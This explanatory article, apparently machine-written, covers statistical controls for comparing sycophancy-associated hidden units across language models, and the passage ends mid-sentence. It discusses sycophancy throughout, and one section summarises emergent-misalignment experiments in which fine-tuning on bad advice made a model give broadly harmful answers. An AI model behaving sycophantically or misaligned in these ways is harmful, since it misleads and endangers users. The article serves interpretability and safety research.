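# Random-coordinate baselines for comparing behaviour-associated representations across neural networks

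## How behaviour-associated coordinates are compared across models

A random-coordinate baseline is a control for experiments that compare the internal workings of neural networks. In these experiments, researchers search one language model for components whose activity is associated with a behaviour, such as sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user at the expense of the truth. They repeat the search in a second model and compute a score for how well the two sets of components correspond. The baseline is the score for the same number of randomly chosen components. A score of 0.9 is far above the baseline if random components score 0.1, but much closer to it if they score 0.8.

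The components are hidden units. A language model is a stack of layers, each containing a multilayer perceptron (MLP). For every token (a word or piece of a word), the MLP computes several thousand intermediate numbers and then combines them into an update to the model's running representation of the text. Each number is the activation of one hidden unit. A coordinate here means one MLP unit in one layer, such as unit 500 in layer 12. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers of 14,336 units, or 458,752 coordinates.

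*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares sycophancy-associated coordinates across 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The paper's main subject is what further training does to a model's internal structure. The cross-model comparison is a preliminary to that, but it is the part where a baseline matters most.

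### Why unit 500 has no counterpart

The naive way to compare two models would be to check whether the same unit numbers turn up in both. Unit numbers carry no information, though. In its simplest form, a layer of $N$ hidden units computes a sum,

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{a}_j\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_j^\top \mathbf{x} + b_j),$$

where $\mathbf{w}_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and bias of unit $j$, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $\mathbf{a}_j$ holds the outgoing weights. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swap units 500 and 7, each together with its weights, and the layer computes exactly what it computed before. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets this out formally as the permutation symmetry of a hidden layer. Training starts from random weights, so which of the equivalent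 orderings a training run ends up with is an accident. Two runs of the very same architecture have no reason to agree on unit 500, and two models of different widths do not even have the same list of numbers.

The size of an activation is similarly arbitrary. If $\sigma(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\sigma(z)$ for positive $\alpha$, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. In the gated MLPs of Llama and similar models, the scaling factor can also be negative, so the sign of an activation is arbitrary too.

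Renumbering a model's units does not change each unit's pattern of activity over many texts. If we run the same 1,000 texts through both models and record every unit's activation on each text, we get a data matrix with 1,000 rows for each model. Row $i$ of both matrices belongs to the same text, so the rows are matched records. Each column lists one unit's activations, so we can measure how closely a column from one matrix follows a column from the other without knowing where in its layer either unit sits.

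*Convergent Learning* (2015) paired single units between separately trained copies of one architecture, mainly by correlation. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared units across language models that differ only in their random starting point. The paper's reasoning is that this is the smallest possible change, so the similarity found here bounds what to expect after larger changes. According to the literature review in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), early work found little direct matching between units, while later work found some units that recur across training runs. Matching is difficult, according to the same review, because many units respond to several unrelated things. A signal carried by one unit in model A may be spread over five units in model B, each of which also responds to other things. This is the reason for comparing groups or weighted sums of units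 instead of single units.

### Correlation, principal components and canonical correlation

The correlation of two lists $x$ and $y$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

Suppose a unit in model A has activations 1, 2, 3, 4 on four texts, and a unit in model B has activations 10, 30, 20, 40 on the same texts. The deviations from the mean are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 for the first unit and −15, 5, −5, 15 for the second. The products of the paired deviations sum to 40, and the squared deviations sum to 5 and 500, so $r = 40/\sqrt{5 \times 500} = 0.8$. The second unit's larger scale does not affect $r$. Flipping its sign would give −0.8, which is an equally good match because the sign is arbitrary. Reordering model B's activations can change $r$, so both units' activations must be listed in the same text order.

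A set of 60 coordinates gives 60 columns, many of them correlated. Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses them. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that has the largest variance when the squared weights must add up to 1. The second has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For example, if two coordinates each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.8, the first component is $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, with variance 1.8, and the second is $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, with variance 0.2. The first component therefore accounts for 90% of the total variance. If the correlation were 0.6, it would account for 80%, and a researcher who wanted to keep 90% would need both components.

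Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two models' principal components, which PCA computes separately for each model. It finds the weighted sum of model A's components and the weighted sum of model B's components that correlate most strongly with each other, then the most strongly correlated second pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The correlations within these pairs, $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots$, are the canonical correlations.

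For an example, let model A have two components $a_1$ and $a_2$, uncorrelated and with variance 1. Let model B also have two:

$$b_1 = \frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b_2 = 0.6\,\frac{a_1-a_2}{\sqrt2} + 0.8\,e,$$

where $e$ is noise of variance 1 that occurs only in model B. No single component of A correlates with a single component of B at more than 0.71. But the sum $(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt2$ correlates with $b_1$ perfectly, so $\rho_1 = 1$, and the difference $(a_1-a_2)/\sqrt2$ correlates with $b_2$ at 0.6, so $\rho_2 = 0.6$. Model B contains much of what model A contains, in a rotated form that one-to-one comparison partly misses.

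### The records

Wang and colleagues took their texts from a public collection of 3,480 preference pairs. Each pair has a user's message and two prewritten replies, one truthful and one sycophantic. In one pair, the user claims that all smartphones spy on us all the time. Splitting the pairs gives 6,960 records, each with one message and one reply.

Much of a reply is courtesy and padding, so the researchers used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of the 23 models in the comparison, to copy the continuous passage that conveys each reply's stance towards the claim. They gave it each reply without the other reply in its pair. It produced an exact quotation for 6,678 records (95.9%), and the researchers dropped the other 282. The remaining records consist of 3,344 truthful and 3,334 sycophantic replies, including both replies from 3,206 of the original pairs.

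All 23 models read the same fixed replies and generate no text. Because each model tokenizes text differently, the researchers located the stance by character position and then mapped that position to each model's tokens. The mapping worked for every record in every model, so record 1,000 is the same message and reply throughout, which allows correlations across models. The label "sycophantic" describes the reply being read, so a coordinate can qualify by reacting to flattering agreement that the model would never have written.

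### Two ways to measure a coordinate: ACT and NOC

For each record, Wang and colleagues reduced a coordinate's activity to one number, an average over the stance tokens. They did this in two versions. ACT is the plain activation. If $M$ is the set of stance tokens and $a_{t,j}$ the activation of unit $j$ at token $t$, then

$$\mathrm{ACT}_j = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} a_{t,j}.$$

NOC, short for normalised output contribution, measures how much the unit adds to what its layer puts out. Unit $j$ contributes the vector $a_{t,j}\mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}_j$, where $\mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}_j$ holds its outgoing weights, and the layer's output $\mathbf{o}_t$ is the sum of these vectors over all units. The main text defines the contribution at token $t$ as

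$$\nu_{t,j} = \frac{\langle a_{t,j}\mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}_j,\ \mathbf{o}_t\rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{o}_t\rVert^2 + \varepsilon},$$

with a tiny $\varepsilon$ to prevent division by zero. This quantity is positive for a unit that pushes the output in the direction it actually takes and negative for a unit that pushes against it, and over all units of a layer it adds up to 1. The experiments, however, used a simpler stand-in, as an appendix explains:

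$$c_{t,j} = \frac{|a_{t,j}|\,\lVert \mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}_j\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{o}_t\rVert + 10^{-8}}, \qquad \mathrm{NOC}_j = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M} c_{t,j}.$$

The two formulas give different scores for a layer whose two units contribute $(3, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, for a total output of $(2, 0)$. The first formula gives the units scores of 1.5 and −0.5, while the second gives 1.5 and 0.5. The second formula keeps the size of a contribution and discards its direction, so every NOC value used to compute the published scores is zero or positive.

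NOC has one clear advantage over ACT for comparison across models, which is that it doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of a unit's activations. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doubles $|a_{t,j}|$ and halves $\lVert\mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}_j\rVert$, so their product is unchanged.

### Selecting the behaviour-associated set

Out of several hundred thousand coordinates per model, the researchers wanted the few that predict sycophancy. Their selection step follows *H-Neurons* (2025), a search for units that go with hallucination. The tool is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability:

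$$P(\text{sycophantic}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}+b)}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ holds the NOC values of all coordinates in the model. Fitting means choosing the weights that minimise

$$\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + C\sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_i+b)}\right),$$

with $y_i = 1$ for positive examples, $y_i = -1$ for negative ones, and $C = 1$ in this case. The first term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute weights. It drives almost all weights to exactly zero. The argument for a linear classifier in *H-Neurons* is that each weight can then be read directly as that unit's contribution to the log-odds of the behaviour.

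The positive examples are the stance tokens of sycophantic replies. The negative examples fall into three groups: the stance tokens of truthful replies, all other tokens in the sycophantic records, and all other tokens in the truthful records. These other tokens include the user's message. *H-Neurons* added such tokens to avoid selecting units that handle syntax or general text generation. However, a unit that responds to any statement of opinion, sycophantic or truthful, also helps distinguish the positives from the two groups of other tokens, so some coordinates may have been selected because they respond to stance rather than sycophancy.

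Wang and colleagues kept every coordinate with a positive classifier weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, 149 coordinates had non-zero weights, 92 of them positive. Across the 23 models, the behaviour-associated set has between 42 and 101 coordinates, with a mean of 66. They used the same set for both ACT and NOC.

This set is predictive, but other sets would be too. If two units carry the same signal on the same scale, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) predict equally well and incur the same penalty, so the choice of unit is arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a test of the *H-Neurons* method, found that L1 selection picks representatives from clusters of correlated units. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports that selection from contribution features of this sort is unstable, so it refits on resampled data and keeps only units selected in more than 60%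 of the refits. Wang and colleagues used no comparable filter. Unstable selection is probably less harmful to a comparison between models than to a claim about particular units, because a substitute from the same cluster has nearly the same column of values.

The scale of the features also matters, because the classifier received NOC values that had not been adjusted to a common variance. A unit whose values vary ten times as widely needs a weight only a tenth as large to have the same effect, so its penalty is also a tenth as large. All else equal, this tilts the selected sets towards coordinates with large contributions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scale may have influenced the selection.

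### Charts and the four alignment scores

The next step reduces each behaviour-associated set to a chart, which consists of the fewest leading principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. The number of components is the chart's rank $k$. ACT charts have ranks from 2 to 22, with a mean of about 9, and NOC charts have ranks from 12 to 38, with a mean of about 25.

It is not quite clear whether the features are standardised before PCA. The main text says they are (shifted to mean 0 and scaled to variance 1), but the two appendices that describe the computation in most detail mention only the shift. For two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, standardising gives two components with half the variance each, while subtracting only the mean gives a first component that consists of the higher-variance coordinate and holds 99% of the variance. Some ACT charts are very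 small (62 coordinates of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reduce to 2 components). This could be because a few high-variance units dominate, but a signal shared by most of the 62 coordinates would produce the same result.

PCA also does not use the labels. Its first component is the direction in which the selected coordinates vary most, which may not be the direction that separates sycophantic from truthful replies. Wang and colleagues report the cosine between the first component and the classifier's weight vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The cosine averages 0.46 in NOC and 0.06 in ACT.

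Each model $m$ now has a matrix $Z_m$ with 6,678 rows and $k_m$ columns, and the comparison of any two models comes down to their matrices $Z_A$ and $Z_B$. There are four alignment scores. Primary CCA is the largest canonical correlation, and mean CCA is the average of all of them:

$$\text{primary} = \rho_1, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\rho_j, \qquad q = \min(k_A, k_B).$$

Primary CCA shows whether the two charts share at least one direction, and mean CCA shows whether the agreement extends to the rest of the smaller chart.

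The top-two score uses only the first two components of each model. It pairs each of A's two with each of B's two, fits a straight line for each of the four mappings, and takes the best correlation between fitted and actual values. The reason for trying all four is that the component of interest may come first in one model and second in the other. The straight line turns out to be idle. A fit $\hat z = \alpha + \beta x$ is only a shifted and rescaled copy of $x$, and least squares gives $\beta$ the same sign as the correlation, so $\hat z$ correlates with its target exactly as strongly as $x$ does, with any minus sign removed. Writing $z_{A,i}$ for column $i$ of $Z_A$, the score is therefore

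$$\text{top-two} = \max_{i,j\in\{1,2\}} \left|\operatorname{corr}(z_{A,i},\,z_{B,j})\right|,$$

the largest of four absolute correlations.

The full-chart score asks for more. A linear regression predicts every component of B's chart from all the components of A's chart together, and the score is the average correlation between prediction and target:

$$\text{full-chart}(A\to B) = \frac{1}{k_B}\sum_{j=1}^{k_B}\operatorname{corr}(\hat z_{B,j},\,z_{B,j}).$$

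This score has a direction, since A may predict B better than B predicts A.

The two-component example from earlier shows how far the four can differ on the same data:

| Score | Value in the example | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Primary CCA | 1.00 | $(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt2$ matches $b_1$ exactly |
| Mean CCA | 0.80 | average of 1.0 and 0.6 |
| Top-two | 0.71 | best single pairing, $a_1$ or $a_2$ with $b_1$ |
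| Full-chart, A to B | 0.80 | $b_1$ predicted at 1.0, $b_2$ at 0.6 |
| Full-chart, B to A | 0.82 | $a_1$ and $a_2$ each predicted at 0.82 |

Wang and colleagues call the two linear scores held-out in the main text, which would mean they fitted the regressions on some records and scored them on others. But the appendices that define the scores describe only a fit over the common set of records, with no such split. This hardly matters for the top-two score, because a fitted line can change only the sign of a correlation. It matters more for the full-chart score, because its regression has a weight for every source component, and fitting and scoring on the same records can only inflate the result.

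Twenty-three models make 253 pairs, 193 of which join models from different families. The top-two score of the behaviour-associated sets averages 0.784 in ACT and 0.958 in NOC over all 253 pairs. A correlation of 0.958 between single components of two separately built models does not by itself show that they represent sycophancy in the same way, because it is the best of four candidates and both models processed the same 6,678 texts. Judging whether 0.958 is high requires a baseline.

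## Building a matched-size random control

Wang and colleagues report a top-two score of 0.958, against a random baseline of 0.495. Coordinates chosen without regard to sycophancy therefore still correlate at about 0.5 between models.

Random components also have a surprisingly large effect in ablation experiments, where researchers disable a group of units and measure how much worse the model gets. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), researchers set the activations of the 1% of units they had linked to a grammatical phenomenon to an average value. The models' performance on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences fell by 7.88% on average. Doing the same to random units lowered performance by 5.82%, about three quarters as much. The 7.88% drop is therefore much weaker evidence that the selected units handle grammar than it would be if disabling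 random units had no effect.

### The procedure

For the 23-model comparison, a full version of the control would go like this:

1. For each model, count the coordinates in its behaviour-associated set. Llama-3.1-8B has 92 and Gemma-2-2B-it has 42.
2. Draw that many coordinates at random from the same model's MLP units, without repeats. Use this one random set for both ACT and NOC, and in all 22 pairs that include the model.
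3. Take the values of the drawn coordinates on the same 6,678 records, averaged over the same stance tokens.
4. Standardise the values exactly as in the original analysis, run PCA, and keep enough components to explain 90% of the variance.
5. Compute the four alignment scores for every pair of models. For the top-two score, try all four mappings again and keep the best.
6. Average each score over the 253 pairs. This gives one value of the baseline for each score.
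7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with fresh draws, say 999 times, and compare the observed average with all 999 values.

Repeating the random draw takes little compute because it doesn't require running the language models again. A table with one value per record for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 coordinates holds about 3 billion values, or 12 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the sparse classifier already needed a table of this kind for NOC. With the tables on disk, each new draw means reading about 66 columns per model, running 23 small PCAs and making 253 small comparisons.

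Steps 3 to 5 must be the same as in the original analysis because each of them can raise or lower a score by itself. The one thing the procedure deliberately leaves out is the classifier's search for coordinates that follow the label. (That search can produce some agreement between models too, which is a matter for shuffled-label controls.)

Wang and colleagues describe a control that changes only the coordinates and keeps the same model, records, scoring and rule for choosing the number of components. This corresponds to steps 1 to 6. In describing the control, they don't say how many draws they made, and they report one average for each score in ACT and one in NOC, with no spread over draws.

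### What the random set should have in common with the real one

Each model's random set should have the same number of coordinates as its real set. The real sets average 66 coordinates, but giving every model 66 random coordinates would leave Llama-3.1-8B with 26 too few and Gemma-2-2B-it with 24 too many. Larger random sets tend to score higher because combining more units brings out the variation they share. The baseline would therefore be too low for some model pairs and too high for others.

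The distribution of units across layers is a bigger problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sycophancy-associated coordinates cluster in several layers, particularly middle and later ones, while a uniform draw of 92 coordinates puts about three in each of the 32 layers. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to sycophancy, random late-layer units align across models at 0.6 and random early-layer units at 0.2. A behaviour-associated set of late-layer units would then beat a uniform baseline even if it aligned no better than any other late-layer set. Matching the layer counts fixes this, so a real set with seven units in layer 20 gets a control with seven random units from layer 20.

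It is unclear whether Wang and colleagues matched their random sets by layer. Their appendix on robustness describes random sets "sampled from the same model and layer distribution". The appendix that defines the alignment scores describes "a random coordinate set of the same cardinality" and doesn't mention layers. The two descriptions are compatible, since a layer-matched set also has the same cardinality. But the second directly precedes the published scores, and a reader who followed it would draw from the whole model. If the random score of 0.495 was computed that way, some of the gap between 0.495 and 0.958 may be due to depth. The gap could also be too small, if random units from the same layers as the behaviour-associated units align worse than average.

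Activation variance matters most when the analysis centres the features without scaling them before PCA, because a random set's score can then depend on a single high-variance unit. Another draw might contain no such unit and give a chart with dozens of components. The real sets probably have atypical variance, because the classifier tends to select coordinates with large contributions.

Standardising removes differences in scale but not in sparsity, which is how rarely a unit is active. Two units that are each active on only 7 of the 6,678 records have a correlation of practically zero if they share no active record, and about 0.14 if they share one. A random set full of such units would usually score low because there is little activity to correlate, and a real set of frequently active units would look good in comparison. To match both scale and sparsity, researchers could sort each layer's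 units into ten groups by variance and ten by how often they are active, then replace every real coordinate with a random one from the same cell of this grid. In Llama-3.1-8B, a cell would hold 143 units on average.

Ablation studies face the same difficulty, and *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) uses several controls to address it. The paper studies "keystone" neurons, a small group whose removal makes a language model collapse. One control removes the same number of random neurons from a single type of weight matrix at a time, to test whether keystone neurons matter only because of the type of matrix they are in. Another removes neurons with large weights, to test whether weight size alone explains the effect. A third removes more and more random neurons until the damage is comparable. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on all four benchmarks fell to zero only after close to 10% of all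 neurons had been removed this way.

Unlike the other properties, rank is an outcome of the analysis. The 62 selected coordinates of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct need only 2 components in ACT, while 62 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance would need 56. Real random sets will fall somewhere in between, but they could easily need more components than the selected set, and scores that average over components, such as mean CCA, are hard to compare between charts of very different rank. Wang and colleagues applied the 90% rule afresh to the random sets, but the table of the control's scores doesn't include their ranks. Computing two baselines would be more informative. One would use the 90% rule, which treats low rank as part of what is special about the selected coordinates. The other would give each random chart the same rank as the chart it replaces, which takes rank out of the comparison.

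The control uses the same records and candidate mappings as the real comparison if the researchers follow steps 3 and 5. Two unrelated variables measured over $n$ independent records typically have a correlation of magnitude around $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.012 for 6,678 records and 0.045 for 500. Running the control on a subsample to save time would therefore raise its score by chance alone. Running it on different texts, such as encyclopaedia articles, would also change what the units respond to. If the real sets are scored on the best of four pairings but the random sets only on the pairing of their first components, the baseline will be too low.

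### The number of draws and the p-value

Very different distributions can have an average of 0.495. All random draws might score between 0.45 and 0.54, in which case 0.958 is far above that range. Or half might score 0.10 and the other half 0.89, in which case 0.958 is only slightly better than what a random set scores half the time. Telling these cases apart requires more than one draw.

Reporting how many standard deviations the real set lies above the mean of the random draws does not work if a few draws are extreme. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares ablations of concept-related neurons with ablations of random sets of the same size. A few of the random sets included neurons that the model depends on heavily, which gave the distribution a long tail, and its spread kept growing as more draws were added. The paper therefore reports the difference from the random mean without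 dividing it by the standard deviation.

A p-value based on ranks doesn't have this problem. Let $B$ be the number of draws and $b$ the number of draws that score at least as high as the real set. Then

$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

If the behaviour-associated set were no different from a random draw, the real score and the $B$ random scores would be $B+1$ draws from one distribution, and each would have a $1/(B+1)$ chance of being the highest. The 1 in the formula's numerator counts the real set itself. Without it, a real set that beats all 99 random sets would get $p = 0/99 = 0$, which would mean that a random set could never score so high, and 99 draws are not enough to establish that. With it, the result is $p = 1/100 = 0.01$, the lowest value possible with 99 draws.

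| Draws | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 320 | 0.0031 |
| 999 | 0.001 |
| 5,059 | 0.0002 |

More draws also make the p-value more stable. If a random set has a 3% chance of matching the real score, 99 draws give a p-value of about 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so one researcher might report 0.02 and another 0.06. With 999 draws, the standard deviation falls to 0.005.

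Researchers who run several tests need more random draws, because correcting for multiple tests lowers the p-value a result must reach. *Calibrated concept profiles* tests 16 concepts against 320 random sets each. Under the Holm correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, the smallest of 16 p-values has to be at most $0.05/16 = 0.003125$. The smallest p-value that 320 draws can produce is $1/321 = 0.003115$, just below that threshold. At the end of training, 8 of the 16 concepts exceeded all 320 random sets and passed the correction. With 300 draws, all 8 would have failed, because the smallest possible p-value would have been above the threshold.

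Testing on many texts does not replace testing many random draws of the control set. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares the ablation of selected neurons with matched random controls using paired t-tests over 100 examples. A small p-value from these tests is evidence that the gap would appear again with other examples, but it doesn't show how a newly drawn random set would have performed.

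### Why 253 pairs are not 253 tests

If the behaviour-associated sets had an even chance of scoring above the baseline in each of the 253 pairs, and the pairs were independent, the probability of their doing so in every pair would be $2^{-253}$. But the pairs are made from only 23 models, so each model appears in 22 of them. A random set that happens to contain a few unusually well-aligned coordinates will raise up to 22 baseline scores at once.

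The effect on the average is easy to calculate. Let each pair's score vary over random draws with variance $\sigma^2$, let the scores of two pairs that share a model have correlation $c$, and let pairs without a common model be uncorrelated. Each pair shares a model with 42 others (21 through each of its two models), so the average over all pairs has variance

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{253}\,(1+42c).$$

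If $c = 0$, this is the usual formula for 253 independent values. In this setup $c$ can be at most 0.5, where the variance is $\sigma^2/11.5$, about the same as for 11 or 12 independent pairs. With $c = 0.25$, the variance is the same as for 22 independent pairs.

This is why step 2 uses the same random set for a model in all of its pairs. The random averages then have the same dependence between pairs as the real average, so the p-value needs no further correction. Drawing a new random set for every pair would make the pairs' scores independent, which would make the baseline's spread too narrow by a factor of up to 4.7. The formula also suggests that the 0.495 may be fairly stable even if Wang and colleagues drew only one set per model, because it averages over 23 random sets. The baseline for any individual pair would be much less certain.

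Testing which individual pairs align better than chance requires 253 p-values and a correction for multiple tests. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, and no pair can pass it with fewer than 5,059 draws.

None of these p-values account for uncertainty from the choice of models. Of the 23 models, 20 form ten pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Mean CCA in ACT averages 0.754 for these pairs, compared with 0.480 for pairs from different families, so the models amount to about 13 separate cases from four families. Redrawing coordinates shows how unusual the selected sets are within these models, but a claim about language models in general would also need to allow for which models were included.

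### A control with one draw: the persona subspace

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, uses a random control in a setting where each draw is resource-intensive. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on bad material from a narrow domain, such as reckless financial advice, can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf hypothesizes that this training uses the model's existing representation of what kind of person is writing.

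To find that representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf had the model read identical responses twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as cautious. The internal state at each token is a vector $\mathbf{h}$ of 5,120 numbers, and the difference between the two readings shows how the description changes it. Up to four leading directions of these differences, at each of three layers, make up the persona subspace. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from $\mathbf{h}$ throughout:

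$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - QQ^\top\mathbf{h},$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. For the control, Nadaf filled a matrix of the same shape with random numbers, made its columns perpendicular unit vectors as well, and removed that subspace at the same layers.

| Fine-tuning on bad advice | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| No subspace removed | 27.7% |
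| Persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same rank removed | 27.5% |

One weakness Nadaf concedes is that the control used only one random subspace. The experiment had three training runs per condition, but all three control runs removed the same subspace, so they show how much the result varies across training runs but not across random subspaces. With only one random subspace, the add-one formula cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

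The control matches the rank, the layers and the operation, but not how much the model uses the subspace. A random subspace of rank $k$ in $d$ dimensions contains on average $k/d$ of a vector's squared length, here $4/5120$, or 0.08%. The persona subspace contains much more. Before the experiment, Nadaf had decided to rely on a different intervention if activations barely extended along the persona directions, and set the threshold at 5% of their typical length. At least one direction met this threshold, while the median for a random direction is about 0.9%. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of removing this particular subspace from the effect of removing something the model uses a lot.

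I think the second weakness is far more serious, because more draws would not fix it. For any given activation vector, fewer than one in a thousand random rank-4 subspaces carry more than 0.4% of its squared length. Nadaf could have fine-tuned the model with 999 random subspaces, and every run would most likely have ended near 27.5%. The resulting p-value of 0.001 would only confirm what nobody doubted, that the persona subspace is not a typical random subspace.

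In Nadaf's experiments, removing the persona subspace also reduced the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach from 90.2% of answers to 0.0%, as one would expect if the removal did general damage to the model's ability to play a bad character. The persona subspace also overlaps with a direction associated with the model's usual assistant role, but misalignment still fell to 0.0% when Nadaf took that overlap out of the subspace and repeated the experiment. Damage to the assistant role is therefore probably not the explanation, but a control with equal usage would have addressed the whole class of such explanations.

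Another of Nadaf's controls shows the value of running random changes through the full analysis. Fine-tuning three models, each on a different kind of bad advice, shifted their internal states in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.90 after Nadaf subtracted a component common to all three. The chance level from geometry alone is 0.014, but random weight changes of matching form reached 0.11 in the same computation because the subtraction itself leaves some correlation. This higher baseline matters little for a similarity of 0.90, but a similarity of 0.10 would have looked like seven times chance despite being below what random changes produce.

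### When the match is too close

A control with the same usage as the persona subspace would have to be drawn from directions along which the model's activations vary a lot. There are far fewer than 5,120 such directions, so a random subspace drawn from them may well overlap with the persona subspace. Removing the control would then also prevent some of the misalignment, which would shrink the gap between the two conditions even if the persona subspace were the entire cause. Nadaf could avoid this overlap by making the control perpendicular to the persona subspace, though a perpendicular direction can still carry related information.

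Units that nearly duplicate a selected coordinate stay in the pool from which the control is drawn. This hardly matters in a uniform draw, since 92 coordinates drawn from 458,752 would include on average only about 0.02 of even the 92 selected ones. But each additional matching criterion shrinks the pool. If the control must come from the same layer and have the same variance, the same sparsity and a similar response to stance tokens, many of the remaining candidates may be near-duplicates. Such a control might score 0.93 against the real sets' 0.958. That small gap would not show that the models lack a shared representation of sycophancy, because the control would contain that representation too.

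Researchers should match properties that affect the score for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, but not properties that are consequences of the behaviour. Some properties, such as variance, can be both. A unit that responds more strongly to sycophantic replies than to truthful ones has a higher variance as a result. With equally many replies of each kind, a difference $\delta$ between the two means adds $\delta^2/4$ to the variance, so a unit with variance 1 within each kind and $\delta = 1$ has a total variance of 1.25. Matching on total variance favours controls that vary more, which may be because they also respond to sycophancy. Matching on the variance within each kind of reply avoids this problem.

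Whether to match the control on layer is harder to decide. If models process sycophancy mainly in certain layers, then being in those layers is part of what distinguishes the selected coordinates, and a layer-matched control removes that difference from the comparison. I would report at least two baselines, one drawn from the whole model and one matched by layer. If the first scores 0.4 and the second 0.7, choosing the right layers accounts for 0.3 of the score, and only the part above 0.7 can be due to the choice of units within those layers.

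## Picking the best of several mappings

The top-two score is the largest of four absolute correlations, so it is usually higher than a typical one of the four. This selection effect raises scores for both behaviour-associated and random sets. Wang and colleagues give it as one of two reasons why random coordinates reach 0.495 in NOC. The other is variation that models share for reasons unrelated to sycophancy.

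### Sampling noise and real differences

Sampling noise alone can make four correlations differ. If the two models' data were independent, one correlation over $n$ records would have an average size of $0.80/\sqrt n$, and the largest of four would average $1.46/\sqrt n$. Picking the best of four raises the expected score from 0.036 to 0.066 with 500 records, and from 0.010 to 0.018 with 6,678 records, which is negligible next to 0.495.

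The pairings can also really differ. Suppose the true correlations of the four pairings vary independently around a mean of 0.30, in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15. The largest of four independent standard normal values averages 1.03, so the best true correlation averages $0.30 + 1.03 \times 0.15 \approx 0.45$. More records cannot lower this figure, because the best pairing really does correlate that strongly. Adding sampling noise to the same example gives:

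| Records | Spread from noise | Total spread | Expected best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.129 | 0.198 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.46 |
| 6,678 | 0.011 | 0.150 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.150 | 0.45 |

Noise adds 0.05 to the expected best with 50 records but less than 0.001 with 6,678, so a larger collection of texts would barely lower a baseline of this kind.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove a limit on how fast the selection effect grows with the number of candidates. Let $M$ candidate scores have a common mean $\mu$, and let large upward deviations be rare in the sense that

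$$P(S_i - \mu \ge t) \le e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$$

for every candidate $i$ and every $t \ge 0$. The maximum can exceed $\mu + t$ only if at least one candidate does, so the probability is at most $M$ times the right-hand side. Adding up these probabilities over all $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i S_i\right] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm and $C = 3$ is large enough for any $M \ge 2$. The proof does not need the candidates to be independent. The next table sets the bound beside the exact value for independent normal scores, with both columns giving the rise above $\mu$ in units of $\sigma$.

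| Candidates $M$ | Expected rise, independent normal scores | Bound with $C = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.53 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 5.00 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 7.90 |
| 16,384 | 3.97 | 9.35 |

The first few candidates raise the expected maximum most, and going from 4 to 1,024 candidates only triples the rise. The bound is loose. In the example with mean 0.30, it allows 0.83, while the expected maximum is 0.45. The bound therefore explains how the maximum grows with the number of candidates, but it cannot replace running the selection on random sets.

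### Two factors in opposite order

The four-way rule is meant for models that rank the same factors differently. This can happen because PCA orders components by variance, which can depend on how many of the selected units respond to each factor.

Let $s$ and $t$ be two uncorrelated factors with variance 1, and let each component be an equal mixture of one factor and noise of its own:

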